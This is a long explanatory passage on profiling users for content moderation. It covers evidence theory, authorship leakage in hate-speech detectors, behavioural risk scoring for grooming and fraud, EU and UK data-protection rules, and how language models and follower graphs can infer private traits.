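In *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026) accept Schauer's claim that all evidence generalises, but object to profiling by prior offences as well as by ethnicity and age. They argue that a profile supports the claim that someone commits a certain type of crime, but not the claim that they committed the crime in question.

In *United States v. Vue*, a 1994 case, prosecutors accused two Hmong brothers of drug offences after a package of drugs came to their address. Police data linked 95% of smuggling cases in Minneapolis to people of Hmong ancestry, who were 6% of the population. If the package alone made guilt 50% likely, taking the brothers' ancestry into account would multiply the odds by 95 ÷ 6, or more than 15, and raise the probability of guilt to over 93%.

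Di Bello and colleagues say that this calculation uses the wrong number. The 95% describes smuggling cases in general, and the share could be very different for cases like this one. In their invented example, burglars with previous convictions commit 40% of daytime burglaries in wealthy areas, 70% of night-time ones there, and 90% and 95% of the corresponding burglaries in poorer areas. The average, about 74%, would be far too high for a daytime burglary in a wealthy area. Since a court rarely knows the right figure, they conclude that the profile is not evidence of guilt for the specific crime.

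Their own numbers seem to support a weaker conclusion. In another of their examples, 1% of the population has a previous conviction for burglary. With that figure, a conviction would multiply the odds of guilt by about 40 even in the wealthy area by day. The investigator doesn't know how much the profile raises the odds of guilt, but it raises them in all four settings. The argument works better where the share of offenders who fit the profile in a specific setting could plausibly be as low as the share in the general population.

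Moderation also differs from a trial because the service usually knows which account posted the comment and has to decide whether the comment is abusive. A record of posting spam has little bearing on whether a sarcastic remark is hateful, and a general record of "violations" lumps spam and hate together. Other parts of a user's history are relevant. Di Bello and colleagues accept evidence of motive, such as a documented conflict between the defendant and the victim, because it is tied to the facts of the case. Similarly, if the person who posted "You need to be taught a lesson" threatened the same target last week, the earlier message helps establish what this one means. The case for ignoring a user's group traits is therefore strong, but it is weaker for a general record of violations and weakest for earlier messages to the same target.

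They also note that people object less to profiles in pretrial decisions, where a judge estimates whether someone will commit any offence. On that reasoning, past violations are more useful for deciding which accounts to watch than for deciding whether a particular comment breaks the rules.

### Detectors that recognise the author

The privacy argument concerns systems not designed to profile anyone. In an August 2026 paper, Meisenbacher and colleagues argue that a detector should not get its accuracy from "identifying authorship cues rather than hate speech signals". A detector can come to rely on authorship cues without any user data, as the classifiers that Arango and colleagues re-tested did. It may then give a harmless post a higher score because the post resembles the writing of someone who often posts hate.

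The earlier experiment, which recovered authors' names from the numbers inside a trained detector, showed that those numbers contained information about authorship. The researchers also found that the author's identity was associated with 22% of the variation in the detector's confidence on Reddit comments and 61% on tweets. This does not prove that the detector was using authorship, because confidence should differ between someone who posts hate every day and someone who never does. The errors are better evidence. The Twitter detector wrongly flagged an average of 16% of an author's harmless tweets, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points between authors. However, these figures come from only ten authors, some of whom wrote few tweets.

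The researchers used three small datasets, each limited to the most active authors because they needed several posts from each person:

- Reddit-25 has 1,154 comments by 25 people, 32% of them labelled hateful.
- Reddit-50 adds the next 25 authors, for 1,795 comments, 29% of them hateful.
- Twitter-10 has 6,792 tweets by ten people from Waseem and Hovy's set, 30% of them hateful.

They then built AgnoSpeech, which rewrites posts in up to three levels before a detector sees them. Suppose a post reads "Leo says those vermin ruined the park again lol". The first level removes names and other direct identifiers, such as "Leo". In the second, a separate model trained to recognise hate speech scores each remaining word by how much its confidence changes when the word is missing. The program keeps the top 60% of words, which might leave "those vermin ruined the park". The third level restores some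 deleted words at random to make the text easier to read. This could bring back "again", or the more personal "lol".

The table gives results for the more thorough of the method's two versions. "Detection accuracy" is the share of posts that a newly trained detector labelled correctly. "Author identified" is how often the researchers could name a post's author from the numbers inside that detector. Always naming the most prolific author would be right 8% of the time on Reddit-25, 5% on Reddit-50 and 53% on Twitter-10.

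| Dataset | Measure | Original text | Identifiers removed | Top 60% of words kept | Some words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-25 | Detection accuracy | 89.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% | 89.3% |
| | Author identified | 39.8% | 32.9% | 16.9% | 22.7% |
| Reddit-50 | Detection accuracy | 86.0% | 81.5% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| | Author identified | 21.7% | 19.8% | 12.3% | 14.8% |
| Twitter-10 | Detection accuracy | 91.0% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 85.6% |
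| | Author identified | 88.2% | 82.1% | 72.9% | 75.1% |

On Reddit, the full method made authors much harder to identify without reducing accuracy. On Twitter, accuracy fell by about five points, and the researchers could still identify the author three times out of four. Methods that protect privacy by adding random noise to the text did worse, and some lost up to 20 points. With several of them, the detector was about 70% accurate on Twitter, which it could have matched by labeling every tweet harmless.

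The Reddit result is less impressive than it looks, because the hateful comments in the original dataset came from keyword searches. A method that keeps the most hateful words will do well when those words decide the label. Nobody has shown that it would do as well on sarcasm, where a detector may need the 40% of words that the method discards. The Reddit-25 test set also has only about 230 comments, so one comment changes the accuracy by almost half a percentage point.

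Meisenbacher and colleagues combine accuracy and privacy in a single score:

trade-off = share of accuracy kept − average share of exposure left

The first term measures accuracy above what a program would get by giving every post the more common label. The second averages four measures of how detectable authorship is. For the full method on Twitter, the score is about 0.74 − 0.40 = 0.34. The average over the three datasets is 0.50, compared with 0.45 for the best existing tool.

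Two of the four measures are doubtful. The first is the accuracy of an attacker trained to recognise authors from their original posts. It fell from 87% to under 1% on Twitter, but the attacker had not trained on altered posts, and always guessing the most prolific author would have been right about 53% of the time. The second is how much false positives vary between authors. This variation dropped to nearly zero even under tools that only delete names and leave authors almost as easy to identify as before. Without these two measures, the Twitter score would be slightly below zero, though the Reddit scores would stay positive.

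The researchers tested only one language model and did not check whether an attacker could infer traits such as political views. AgnoSpeech also cannot hide anything in posts that are already public. It mainly protects people whose posts are shared in a dataset or used to train a detector.

### What a single post leaves out

Defenders of author context reply that one post may not show what its author meant. Kiritchenko and colleagues note that some kinds of abuse can only be defined accurately with information about the author and the recipient. Someone who wants to judge only the post could change the rules to depend on how the words could affect a reader. That would be consistent, but it would also remove jokes between friends. The service could avoid some of these removals by reading the whole conversation or asking users to state their purpose, neither of which requires a profile.

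AgnoSpeech illustrates this disagreement. If a gay man writes "as a gay man" before a reclaimed slur, those words help readers understand the slur but also help an attacker identify him. A program that removes personal clues and keeps the most hateful words may delete the phrase that shows the post is harmless.

The other reply is that a system that ignores who wrote a post can still treat authors unequally. Kiritchenko and colleagues report that leading detectors flag posts by Black writers more often, especially posts in African American English. Keeping the words that a model associates with hate would not solve this, since dialect words could be among them. Eidelson argues that when bias has distorted the evidence about a person, judging them as an individual can require taking their race into account. A service that knows nothing about its authors would also struggle to discover that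 it was misreading some of them.

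## The case for profiling accounts to find abuse that no single post shows

A service that judges posts one at a time misses abuse that no single post shows. A scammer's first message may be a friendly greeting, and the ticket sellers on Dana's forum write as politely as she does. Trust-and-safety teams, the staff who enforce a service's rules, therefore also look at what accounts do over time. The ICO lists grooming, violent extremism, harassment, fraud, spam and fake accounts among the problems that profiling tools can help detect.

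According to the ICO, services consider profiling tools when analysing content isn't enough, or when they have no content to analyse. With end-to-end encryption, for example, only the sender and recipient can read a message. The service can't scan the text, but it usually still knows which account wrote to which, how often, and who blocked whom.

The signs depend on the kind of abuse. An account that sends hundreds of friend requests in an hour is probably run by a program. A romance scammer may start the same conversation with fifty people. In coordinated harassment, two hundred accounts may each send one woman the message "Still waiting for your apology". Any one of those messages could be fair comment, but the harm comes from how many arrive together.

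### One pattern and the people who fit it

Suppose an online game wants to find adults who groom children. It flags any adult's account that, within a week, writes to at least 30 children with whom it shares no contacts, if at least a third of them block it.

To apply the rule, the game must hold the ages of both the adult and the children, and it must check the social graph to see which users are strangers to each other. The rule also uses blocks, which the adult does not fully control because they are other people's reactions to the adult.

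A match shows that an adult approached many children who probably didn't know them, and that many of those children wanted no further contact. It doesn't show what the adult wrote or why. A coach inviting children to try out for a new junior team or a volunteer organising an under-16s tournament could match the rule. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date to get past an age limit would look like an adult messaging children whenever they wrote to people their own age.

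The rule also misses some of the most dangerous people, because blocks mostly record approaches that failed. An adult who picks three children, chats with them about the game for months and wins their trust may never be blocked.

Suppose the game has a million adult accounts, 200 of which belong to groomers. The rule flags 120 of these, along with one in every thousand other adult accounts, or about 1,000. Only 11% of the flagged accounts then belong to groomers, but that is more than 500 times the 0.02% rate among all adult accounts.

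Reviewers could never check a million accounts, but they could check the 1,120 that profiling flags. Nine out of ten people the game flags for grooming have done nothing of the kind, so a flag is useful only as a prompt for human review.

More data could reduce the errors. If the game also checked group memberships, it might find that all the children the coach wrote to belong to one sports club. It would have to process more information about the coach and the children to do this. A smaller profile protects privacy better, but it can expose innocent users to more suspicion.

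### Predicting bans from a user's first posts

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2015), in *Antisocial Behavior in Online Discussion Communities*, tested how early a service could identify users whom moderators would later ban. They used complete records of the comment sections of CNN, the political news site Breitbart and the gaming site IGN from March 2012 to August 2013, covering 1.7 million users and nearly 40 million posts. Moderators had banned 1.7% to 3.3% of users, depending on the site.

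The researchers left out people who had posted links, to exclude spammers, and people with fewer than five posts. This left 11,872 banned users, many of whom had insulted others, provoked arguments or derailed discussions. On CNN, a typical banned user had written 264 posts, while the average user had written 22, so a classifier could have done well just by counting posts. To prevent this, the researchers paired each banned user with someone who posted about as much and as often but had never been banned.

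They then gave a classifier data about each user's first ten posts. The table shows the AUC, averaged over the three sites, as they added more kinds of data.

| Data given to the classifier | Examples | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Length, readability, swearing | 62% |
| Adding activity | Posts per day, posts in one thread | 71% |
| Adding other users' reactions | Up-votes, reports, replies | 79% |
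| Adding moderators' actions | Share of posts deleted | 82% |

General features of users' writing were the weakest predictors, and a separate classifier trained on word pairs did only somewhat better, at 69%. How users behaved and how others reacted to them improved the predictions much more, which supports the case for looking beyond the text. The full classifier still reached 80% with only a user's first five posts, and averaged 74% when trained on one site and tested on another.

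The classifier was also right about 74% of users in a sample where half had been banned. On live services, a far smaller share of users are banned. If the classifier were right about 74% of people in each group, then out of 1,000 CNN commenters it would flag 24 of the 33 whom moderators would ban, along with 251 others. Fewer than one in ten of its flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the classifier distinguished banned users from ordinary users more accurately than from equally active ones.

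Cheng and colleagues also found that their classifier worked much better on people whose posts moderators were already deleting. It identified 99% of banned users who had more than half of their posts deleted, but only 41% of other banned users. Giving the second group more weight in training raised that figure to 57%.

Early detection could still prevent much harm. On average, banned users on CNN lasted 42 days, and moderators deleted 124 of their 264 posts before banning them. A correct warning after ten posts would let moderators step in much sooner.

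However, the researchers found that moderators were more likely to delete posts from the end of banned users' time on the sites than posts of similar quality from the start. Moderators showed no such tendency with other users. A classifier trained on bans therefore learns to predict moderators' growing impatience as well as users' behaviour.

A service that acts too early may also make users behave worse. The researchers compared users whose first five posts were of similar quality. Those who had at least four of the posts deleted by moderators went on to write worse posts than those who had one or none deleted. This was not a controlled experiment, and the researchers measured quality with a program that agreed only moderately with human raters. But it is a reason for caution about restricting newcomers because of a prediction.

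Newcomers may also be the easiest users to drive away, since someone with ten posts has had little chance to form ties in a community. *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) reports that blocked members were less likely to abandon a community if they had interacted with more people in it over a longer time.

The study by Cheng and colleagues is only indirect evidence about grooming and fraud. It concerns public comments, which moderators can read and other users can report. A groomer's victims may never report anything, so a service would have fewer reliable examples for training a classifier.

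### What EU law requires and allows

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates companies that carry or store other people's content. A hosting service is generally not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. This could discourage a service from looking for illegal content, because it might lose its protection by finding some. Under Article 7, a service does not lose that protection merely because it investigates voluntarily, in good faith and with care. Article 8 prevents governments from ordering services to monitor everything their users post.

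Article 23 requires online platforms to warn users who frequently post manifestly illegal content and then, if they continue, suspend them for a reasonable period. It also covers people who frequently send manifestly unfounded reports. A platform can't do this without keeping some record of each account's violations, so the law effectively requires a simple behavioural profile. But that record counts posts that were clearly illegal in themselves, and Article 23 doesn't require platforms to score accounts like those in the grooming example, where the service may not have seen a single illegal message.

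These articles also do not settle whether a service may use personal data to look for abuse. The GDPR requires one of six legal bases for doing so. In its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered "legitimate interests" the most suitable basis for voluntary detection. If a law requires a service to find certain content, the service can rely on that legal obligation instead, but only if the law is clear and precise and people can foresee how it will apply.

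The EDPB also pointed to a passage in the DSA's preamble stating that the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A service that profiles accounts to find groomers therefore can't cite the DSA as its authority. It may not be able to cite an interest in helping the police either. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a private company cannot, in principle, claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime, because such sharing is unrelated to its business. A specific legal duty could justify the sharing.

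A service that wants to protect its own users is on firmer ground, but it still has to pass a test. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) on legitimate interests, which the board adopted in November, set out three conditions that a service must meet before it starts:

- **Interest:** the service pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
- **Necessity:** no method that restricts people's rights less could reasonably achieve the same aim just as effectively.
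- **Balance:** the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses do not outweigh its own interest.

According to the EDPB, protecting users from illegal content clearly satisfies the condition on interest, so the outcome usually depends on necessity and balance. In assessing balance, a service should consider whether users would reasonably expect the processing and whether it involves children. The board also warned that even a low error rate affects many people on a large platform. It expects most services that detect illegal content to need a data protection impact assessment, a documented study of the risks.

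Wünschelbaum argues in *Without Prejudice to What?* that companies' legal duties shape what people can reasonably expect them to do. On this view, users of a large platform should expect it to count their violations, because Article 23 requires this. It is harder to argue that they should expect it to analyse who ignores their messages. The ICO cautions that people may not expect profiling on the scale these tools involve, or understand how it affects them.

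### Objections to the guidelines

The board invited comments on its draft until the end of October 2025. It received 33 replies, more than half of them from companies and business associations.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, worried that services would find it too easy to justify profiling. Its *Consultation Response by European Digital Rights for the Draft EDPB Guidelines* (2025) warns of "lawful-basis inflation", in which companies automatically claim a legal obligation or legitimate interest for anything connected with the Digital Services Act. EDRi argued against presuming that automated moderation is necessary when it creates new risks of error, discrimination and deterring lawful speech. It also wanted the European Data Protection Board to stop companies from using moderation as a pretext to process data for other purposes, such as advertising.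 This concern is realistic, because a record of whom people talk to and what they respond to would also be useful to advertisers.

DOT Europe (2025), an association of internet companies, made the opposite complaint, that the draft put privacy above all the DSA's other aims. It objected to the board's statement that detection tools tend to have high error rates, arguing that this describes the technology at one moment and that the tools will improve. It also feared that critics could use even minor mistakes to argue that a service had no right to look for abuse at all.

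DOT Europe is right that better tools would change the calculation. If the game's rule matched one in 10,000 innocent adults instead of one in 1,000, it would wrongly flag about 100 people instead of 1,000. But groomers are so rare that it would still flag almost as many innocent people as groomers. Services would need extremely accurate tools to eliminate the problem.

The EDPB announced the final version of the guidelines in September 2026. According to its report on the consultation (EDPB, 2026), it now acknowledges in the text that services often need to process personal data to detect illegal content. The draft had told them to avoid doing so as far as possible. This is a concession to the industry's view, but services must still meet the test of necessity, which comes from the GDPR itself. Even if a service needs some personal data, it may not need a profile of every account.

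### Could a less intrusive method find the same abuse?

The operator of the game in the grooming example would have to compare its scoring rule with other ways of protecting children. The table lists some of them.

| Method | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make it easier for children to report messages | The reported conversation | Children who trust a groomer may not report them |
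| Stop adults from messaging children they don't know | Ages and existing contacts | Some adults register as children, and coaches can't make contact |
| Limit how many strangers anyone can message in a day | A daily count of messages | Patient groomers contact few children |
| Scan the text of every message | All conversations | Fails if messages are encrypted or sound harmless |
| Score accounts | Ages, contacts, messages and blocks | Flags innocent adults and misses groomers whom nobody blocks |

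Stopping adults from messaging unknown children is probably the best alternative to scoring. It prevents the contact instead of detecting it afterwards, and it doesn't label anyone as a suspect. If the game knows its users' ages fairly reliably, it would struggle to justify scoring every adult as well. But if many groomers register as children, it has a better case for looking at conduct. The answer depends on the particular service, and both the EDPB and the ICO expect the service to prove its case.

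Other patterns may not require a profile of the sender. A service could detect coordinated harassment by counting the messages that reach one person, and offer to hide replies from strangers when the number suddenly rises. It would not have to record who took part. A daily limit on friend requests would slow down fake accounts without the service having to decide which ones are fake.

Because the necessity condition includes the word "effectively", services don't have to choose a less intrusive method if it works much less well. In the results from Cheng and colleagues, observing five posts instead of ten lowered the AUC from 82% to 80%, so a service would have little reason to watch newcomers for more than five posts. Using only the share of posts that moderators had deleted lowered it to 73%. A service could reasonably say that this record is less effective than the full profile, but it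 would then have to show that the improvement justifies collecting the other data.

That judgement also depends on the harm. A service that could justify analysing a month of message records to find people who groom children might not be able to justify the same analysis to find people who post off-topic comments. Some kinds of profile, such as those that reveal a user's religion or sexual orientation, need an even stronger justification.

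## Can a profile leave out identity? Traits, proxies and privacy

The online game's grooming rule relies mainly on behaviour. In a 2019 question about privacy, Mishra and colleagues implied that behaviour is a better basis for a profile than traits such as gender and race. A service that agreed could delete every identity trait from its records and profile users by behaviour alone.

Leaving traits such as gender and race out of a profile would stop a detection system from using recorded traits to treat people differently. It would do much less for privacy, because online behaviour reflects who people are, and anyone with enough behavioural data can often work out the missing traits. Researchers call a feature a proxy if it correlates with a trait closely enough to stand in for it.

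### Recovering a trait that the service deleted

Many proxies come from homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. *Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes status homophily, where people connect with others of a similar age, race or education, from value homophily, where they share beliefs or behavior. A service trying to detect hate speech looks for value homophily, because people who post abuse often follow one another. But a follower link doesn't show why someone made it, so a profile built from links also reflects age, race and education.

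Suppose Dana's forum deletes her gender but keeps the list of accounts she follows. Half of the forum's users are women. Many users state their gender, so the engineers can see which accounts users of each gender follow.

| Account Dana follows | Women among its followers | Men among its followers | Effect on the odds that Dana is a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's five-a-side league | 80% | 20% | × 4 |
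| Coach who trains mothers | 75% | 25% | × 3 |
| Shop selling goalkeeping gloves | 40% | 60% | × 0.67 |
| Local football news | 50% | 50% | × 1 |

Before looking at the list, the engineers would put the odds at 1:1. Multiplying by each effect in turn gives 8:1, or a probability of 89%. This is somewhat too high, because the calculation treats the four accounts as separate pieces of evidence, and many of the women who follow the league probably also follow the coach.

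The forum could also delete the league and the coach from Dana's list, since they are obvious clues. Weak clues are harder to remove. If she followed ten accounts whose followers were each 60% women, none would look revealing, but together they would give odds of about 58:1 that she is a woman.

In *Predicting the Demographics of Twitter Users from Website Traffic Data*, Culotta, Kumar and Cutler (2015) combined estimates of who visits various websites, for example that half of Gizmodo's visitors have a bachelor's degree, with data on who followed those sites on Twitter. Their model predicted the sites' audiences by gender, age, ethnicity, education, income and whether they had children, with an average correlation of 0.77. It predicted individual users' gender and ethnicity nearly as well as a model trained on labelled people. Using ten randomly chosen accounts that each person followed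 gave 90% of the accuracy of using 200.

A person's contacts may not resemble them. In *Bias and variance in the social structure of gender*, Altenburger and Ugander (2017) studied Facebook friendships from 2005 at 97 American colleges. At Amherst College, which had almost equal numbers of women and men, 55% of women's friendships were with women and 51% of men's were with men, so a student's friends gave little clue to the student's gender.

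However, some students strongly favoured one gender in their friendships, whatever their own. If 90% of Priya's friends are women, a person on her list of friends is probably a woman, even if that person's other friends are evenly mixed. The researchers hid the genders of half the students and predicted them considerably better from friends of friends than from friends. In simulated networks with no homophily, the genders of a student's friends did not help predict the student's gender, but those of friends of friends still did.

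The data are old and cover only students who had stated their gender as male or female. But the mechanism doesn't depend on Facebook or on students, so a forum could infer Dana's gender after deleting it and all her friends' genders from its records.

### A safer profile that exposes more

Mishra and colleagues (2021) call graph profiles a safer basis than traits such as gender. But they also warn that profiles become more specific as engineers move from hand-picked traits to the graph, so publishing them could expose more about users.

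Both statements can be true, because the first is about faulty generalisations about groups and the second is about privacy. In support of the first, Mishra and colleagues point to research on people whose writing doesn't follow the usual pattern for their gender. A classifier that relied on gender would misjudge them, whereas a graph could link them to the people they talk to. They add that users may not state their traits, or may lie about them.

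These arguments are all about accuracy, but the extra detail is a problem for privacy. Gender divides the 1,836 authors in the follower graph into two large groups. Eleven yes-or-no facts could give every author a different combination, since 2¹¹ is 2,048. Each graph profile has 200 numbers.

The paper attributes the success of graph profiles to homophily, including ties between people with similar demographic traits. If that is right, the profiles still contain information about gender and race, though nobody can read it directly.

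Software could infer users' traits from the vectors that represent them. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Graph Embedding* (2020) describes how an attacker who knows the vectors and traits of some users can train a classifier to predict traits from vectors, then apply it to everyone else's vectors. This works because the vectors correlate strongly with users' features.

Keeping the profiles unpublished limits what outsiders can learn, but the service still has the vectors and can combine them with any other data it holds. Secrecy therefore doesn't help a user who objects to the service itself knowing their religion.

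### What ordinary posts reveal

A single post usually reveals little about its author. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) reports a check of 120 social posts that had passed a filter for demographic clues. Human readers could infer gender from 22 of them, education from 7 and political orientation from only one. Behavioural profiles draw on hundreds or thousands of posts, so clues accumulate like the accounts on Dana's list.

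Language models made this much cheaper. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to infer eight traits, including age, income and location, from comments on 520 Reddit profiles. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 infers that the user lives in Melbourne, where drivers make this manoeuvre. GPT-4 was right 85.5% of the time overall, 97.8% for sex and 62.5% for income. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers.

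GPT-4's 85.5% accuracy applies only to traits that a person could also infer. The researchers had to label the profiles by reading them, and they were reasonably certain of only 1,066 of a possible 4,160 traits, about a quarter. They also chose comments from forums where people were likely to reveal personal details, so the figure does not show how many traits GPT-4 could infer for users in general.

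Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, avoided part of this problem by using 93,591 comments from 208 Reddit users who had displayed their age or sex beside their usernames, so the researchers didn't have to guess these traits. They removed comments that stated either trait directly. Their system had GPT-4o extract facts from each comment, link them into a network and use the network to predict the user's traits. It predicted sex correctly 88.5% of the time and age 80.8% of the time, counting a correct age range as a success.

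Among the 143 users whose histories every method could process, GPT-4o got 94.8% of predictions right when given a user's whole history, against 85.3% for the network. But the network shows which comments led to a prediction, typically about 3% of a user's history.

Users may not be able to hide a trait by deleting a few revealing posts. Khan and colleagues tested this with 30 users whose traits the system had predicted correctly. After the comments it had cited were deleted, its predictions were still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when the same number of comments were deleted at random. Other comments contained much the same information.

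Removing names and places has similar limits. Staab and colleagues ran their comments through a commercial anonymiser that deleted every location it recognised, and GPT-4 still identified where people lived about 55% of the time, down from 86%. *Beyond PII* (2025) finds that these tools do little about indirect clues, such as a landmark that reveals a city.

Private traits can be inferred from more than posts. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026), a study of what playlists reveal about listeners, describes earlier work that predicted sexual orientation and political leaning from Facebook likes, and private traits from emoji use and gameplay records. Inference also doesn't require a large model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could often predict gender and age from Reddit comments better than a naive guess, but had more difficulty with personality.

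None of these experiments used a moderation team's records. If a team kept only blocks and violations, its records would contain less about users' hobbies and opinions than the researchers' data did. A team that also analysed private messages and contacts would have more information than the researchers had.

### When an inference counts as sensitive

The GDPR gives extra protection to special category data. In the UK GDPR, this covers information about race, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used for identification. A service that uses such data needs a legal basis and must also meet a further condition. The ICO's *How do we use profiling tools lawfully?* identifies three conditions likely to suit trust-and-safety work: preventing or detecting unlawful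 acts, meeting regulatory requirements, and safeguarding children and people at risk.

So many records can reveal a person's religion or politics that a rule covering all of them would cover most of what a social network holds. The ICO therefore looks at the service's intentions. A service processes special category data if it intends to infer one of these characteristics, or to treat users differently because of such an inference, whether or not the inference is correct. If a moderator reviewing an account notices that its owner must belong to a certain religious group, but wasn't trying to find this out and doesn't act on it, the service is probably not processing special category data.

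Here is how the test would probably apply to some cases:

| What the service does | Special category data under the ICO's test? |
|---|---|
| Guesses whether an author is gay in order to interpret a slur | Yes, even if the guess is wrong or meant to protect the author |
| Raises the risk scores of people it takes to be Muslim | Yes, including the scores of people who are not Muslim |
| Trains a model on past bans, and the model gives higher scores to people who follow mosques, though nobody intended or noticed this | Probably not |
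| Infers from Dana's contacts that she is a woman and scores her accordingly | No, because gender is not one of the categories |

The test leaves out the cases in the last two rows. Gender, age, income and location get no extra protection, although they are among the traits that researchers infer most successfully. If an unnoticed proxy for religion raises a user's score, the user is as badly off as if the service had deliberately guessed their religion, but the service doesn't have to meet an additional condition. The service must still use personal data fairly and avoid unjust discrimination.

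The test also gives services a reason not to check whether their scores correlate with users' religion. A service that never checks has no intention to infer religion, but checking for bias may require collecting or estimating it.

The EU's Court of Justice has taken a broader view, holding in the 2023 Meta case that the protection applies whether or not a company was trying to obtain sensitive information. Under that approach, the service in the third row would find its model harder to defend, since the data reveal religion whatever the engineers intended.

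Information about conduct can also be sensitive, even when it reveals no trait. UK law separately protects information about criminal offences, which the ICO says can include suspicions and allegations. A note that an adult is probably a groomer could fall under this rule even if the game based it only on message counts and blocks.

### Data given for socialising

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offered another way to judge these uses of data in her 2004 theory of contextual integrity. Under this theory, people lose privacy when information about them moves in ways that break the norms of the setting where they shared it, not whenever others learn something about them. Patients expect their doctor to tell a specialist about a drinking problem, but not their employer.

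She describes a flow of information by who it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender passes it on. When somebody blocks Dana, they tell the forum that they don't want her messages, on the understanding that the forum will stop them. If the forum also uses the block to calculate Dana's risk score, the information, its sender and its recipient stay the same, but the terms have changed, and the person who blocked Dana has unknowingly given evidence against her.

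Using friendship data to detect fraud departs further from the terms on which users shared it. Dana accepted a friend request to talk about football, and the forum treated her acceptance as a sign of fraud.

Nissenbaum treats a flow of information that departs from existing norms as suspect at first, but thinks it may be justified if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old one did. People join a forum to meet others, which is harder when fraudsters are sending them messages. That is a good argument for counting blocks, which already concern unwanted contact. It is a weaker argument for searching private conversations, because people may talk less freely if they expect the forum to analyse what they say. It does not support passing the same records to advertisers.

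The closest legal equivalent is the rule that services must collect personal data for specified purposes. The ICO's *How do we define our purposes for profiling and ensure data minimisation?* explains that a service can reuse data for a new purpose only if it has users' consent or a clear legal provision, or if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. To judge compatibility, the service must consider the link between the purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for users and any safeguards.

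The ICO gives the example of a service that wants to turn its existing records of bans and blocks into a reputation score. The service decides that the purposes are compatible because both concern enforcing its rules, and that users would probably expect the new use. It then recognises that users may not anticipate the score from its privacy policy, and considers updating the policy.

The two conclusions about what users expect are hard to reconcile. A user may know that the forum records bans but not that other people's blocks affect a score. Under Nissenbaum's theory, amending the policy would not settle the matter if few people read it, because the norms of a setting depend on what people there reasonably understand and accept.

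### Friends who are not suspected

A profile built from contacts uses information about people nobody suspects. If Dana has 150 contacts and each of them has 150 more, a method that examines friends of friends could process data about as many as 22,500 of them to score her. According to the ICO, data protection law covers each of these people as fully as it covers Dana.

Friends also affect how much privacy Dana can choose for herself. She might never state her gender, but the forum can infer it because other people stated theirs. She can't undo this by changing her settings, and her friends probably didn't realise they were helping to describe her. Her friends also bear some of the risk, since a contact wrongly marked as a fraudster could raise their scores.

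Services can reduce this intrusion by collecting less. The ICO requires them to use only the data they need for their purpose. They should justify each kind of data at the design stage and review the choice periodically. In one ICO example, a company looks for fake accounts only in the dating section of its site because it has found no need to profile people elsewhere.

Storing counts instead of identities can reduce the risk of proxies in a profile. The game's rule depends on whether an adult wrote to 30 unknown children and ten of them blocked the adult. The game has to look up those accounts to count them, but it doesn't have to store their names in the adult's profile. A list of 30 contacts might reveal a person's religion, which is almost impossible to infer from the number alone.

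Cheng and colleagues' classifier predicted bans without identifying anyone's friends, which suggests that counts can be useful on their own. But counts aren't always neutral, because hostile users may report members of a minority more often. They also can't show which accounts are working together, so a service investigating organised fraud may need to know who is connected to whom. It could limit that analysis to accounts that other evidence has already linked to fraud.

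Engineers could also limit proxies by training a classifier to predict gender or religion from a profile, then dropping or coarsening the features that make this possible before using the profile. Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das (2026), in *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)*, ran this kind of attack on language models trained for six tasks, including detecting offensive language, and inferred users' attributes with up to 75% accuracy. They also reviewed 203 papers on the six tasks and found explicit anonymisation methods in only 12.

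### Traits that justify protection

A service sometimes has a good reason to use a trait such as age. Any rule for finding adults who groom children has to distinguish adults from children. A game that deleted all ages to protect privacy would either miss grooming or treat two 13-year-olds who had just met as a possible threat.

The grooming rule uses age differently from the way some profiles use gender, when they treat young men as more likely to be abusive. Children are entitled to protection, and the rule applies to adults without counting their age as evidence of grooming. An adult who never writes to unknown children will not match it. The ICO's condition for safeguarding children allows services to use even special category data when necessary to protect a child from harm. The ICO also tells services to take extra care with children's own data.

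The protection still reduces everyone's privacy, because the game's operator cannot identify the children without knowing or estimating every user's age. Estimating age from posts would mean analysing everyone's writing, as some chatbot providers now do with conversations. The 80.8% that Khan and colleagues reported for age would also be a poor basis for this decision, because their test accepted age ranges and near misses, while the operator has to distinguish a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

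Protection is a less convincing reason to profile users by religion or sexual orientation. A service might want to know which users are gay so that it can shield them from harassment, but a list of gay users would be dangerous if it leaked or if a hostile government demanded it. The service could instead offer everyone a setting that hides insults or replies from strangers, which users could turn on without explaining why.

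## Do profiles penalise some groups more than others?

A service that keeps identity traits out of its profiles can still suspend people from one group more often than those from another. This is the concern behind Mishra and colleagues' question about bias.

A classifier learns from posts that people have collected and labelled, and demographic bias can enter at both steps. Researchers who search for offensive words collect too many posts from communities that use those words casually. Labellers from outside these communities may then mark friendly posts as offensive. The classifier learns to treat the community's ordinary vocabulary as a sign of abuse, and each mistaken flag can become a violation on a user's record.

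### Dialect mistaken for abuse

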